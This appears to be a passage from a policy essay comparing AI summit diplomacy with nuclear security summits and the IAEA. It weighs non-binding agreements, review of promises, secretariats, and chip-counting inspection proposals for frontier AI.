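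Promises made at AI summits are barely reviewed on a regular basis. Regular review can start without a treaty, as it did at the nuclear security summits, where governments that had refused a reporting form soon published reports anyway. Leaders knew they would meet the same people again in two years and would have to say what they had done. AI ministers also meet repeatedly, but no AI summit has opened with a review of earlier promises.

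The AI summits also have no secretariat. The nuclear summits had none either, and tried to make up for it at the end by handing their work to five existing bodies. One of these, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, was a joint American and Russian project with 89 members, and it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its replacement has 63 members, and NTI (2026) notes that Russia, China and India are not among them. A secretariat can keep track of promises when the host changes, but some disputes between its main members can still stop its work.

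Of these conditions, AI policy has moved furthest on domestic law, though in a different order from banking. The Basel capital ratio came first, and national regulators copied it. With AI, lawmakers have set their own thresholds and definitions, and the summits have given them no common number to adopt. A company can therefore face penalties in Europe that are unrelated to what its government signed at Bletchley.

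AI meets the last condition, since two countries and perhaps a dozen companies build nearly all frontier models. A small group can settle a standard quickly, as Britain and the United States did for banks, but it can also undo one. Twelve countries have recently driven progress on nuclear security, according to NTI, but they cannot make up for decline in the two that hold most of the nuclear material.

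### A step towards binding rules, or a substitute for them

Supporters of non-binding agreements often describe them as a first step. An official in the American Justice Department's antitrust division told Bradley and colleagues that "Nonbindings can be thought of as trust-building exercises." The division uses them with countries such as China and India, with which it has less experience working, and might make a binding agreement later. In diplomacy, the United States and China issued a non-binding communiqué in Shanghai in 1972 and established full diplomatic relations seven years later.

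The nuclear summits also helped a binding agreement gain support. Leaders promised to ratify the amended treaty on nuclear material, and many did. But negotiators had finished that amendment in 2005, five years before the first summit, and the summits produced no new treaty. Kutchesfahani and colleagues point out that there are still no binding international rules or inspections to verify that countries protect their material well.

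Critics worry that an easy agreement removes the pressure for a harder one, and American practice is consistent with that. The average number of binding executive agreements signed each year fell from 257 under Clinton to 148 under Obama, while the use of non-binding ones grew. Some arrangements also stay non-binding for decades. The Helsinki Accords of 1975 eased tension between the Soviet bloc and the West, and the large security organisation that grew out of them still rests on non-binding agreements. The antitrust division initially departed from the pattern its official described, seeking binding agreements early on and becoming more cautious about them later.

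Another explanation for the American numbers is that treaties had become nearly impossible to pass. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress in 2015 that this was why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty. A non-binding agreement displaces a binding one only if the binding one was achievable. For frontier AI, a global treaty is not achievable while Washington rejects international control, so the summits are probably not displacing one.

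Governments can pass national laws without other countries' agreement. Britain has still not passed the law on frontier models that its government promised. Voluntary access to companies' models may have made the law seem less urgent, though there is no direct evidence of this. California's SB 53, by contrast, built on the safety frameworks that large developers were already publishing voluntarily. Their practice had shown legislators that the rule was feasible, and companies that already complied had less reason to oppose it.

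An agreement can also grow stronger without becoming binding. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2017) treats review as separate from legal form. The climate pledges, for example, gained reviewers while their targets stayed non-binding.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. In September 2026, 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution that would have some of the same functions.

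The IAEA verifies that countries without nuclear weapons don't secretly make them. Those that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check that the totals match the state's accounts. If the totals don't match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency also helps countries protect their material from thieves, but there it can offer only voluntary guidance and advice.

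People who want similar inspections for AI usually propose counting chips. If a specialised chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and South Korea, takes 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 116 days on 10,000 chips. That many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make them, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding the site.

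Inspectors would have more trouble learning what went on inside an AI data center than inside a uranium enrichment plant. They can measure how enriched uranium is, and so learn how close it is to being usable in a bomb. Inspecting chips would reveal less, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve advertisements. Judging a model takes tests, and three friendly institutes got three different scores from the same model. A government could also train a model in an inspected building and copy it to a secret one, because a finished model fits on a few disks.

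Another objection is that oversight can take too long to become effective. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the treaty that obliged most countries to accept its inspections did not come into force until 1970. Governments negotiated stronger inspection powers only after inspectors discovered in 1991, following the Gulf War, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. Defenders can answer that the agency could improve only because it already existed. Governments may have less time to learn from failures with AI, since a verified pause becomes unstable in less than two years in Gan's model.

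Countries that accepted nuclear controls received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. But the American programme behind this bargain sent highly enriched uranium to research reactors abroad, and governments later spent years recovering such uranium through the Nuclear Security Summits. Many governments would want a similar deal on AI, with access to advanced models in exchange for inspections, but model weights, once shared, cannot be recovered as the uranium was.

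The most serious objection is that the treaty's full inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency on the same terms would fully inspect Kenya and Norway but not the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. Supporters would have to persuade those two governments to accept inspections that no nuclear power has accepted from the IAEA for its weapons programme.

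The IAEA's advisory work would be much easier to copy. During the summit years, more than two dozen countries asked for or received a mission in which foreign experts visit nuclear sites and recommend ways to protect them better. An AI equivalent could send staff from several testing institutes to examine how a company guards its model weights, which most companies publish little about. The United States or China could invite such a team without a treaty, although each would choose which laboratories the team saw.
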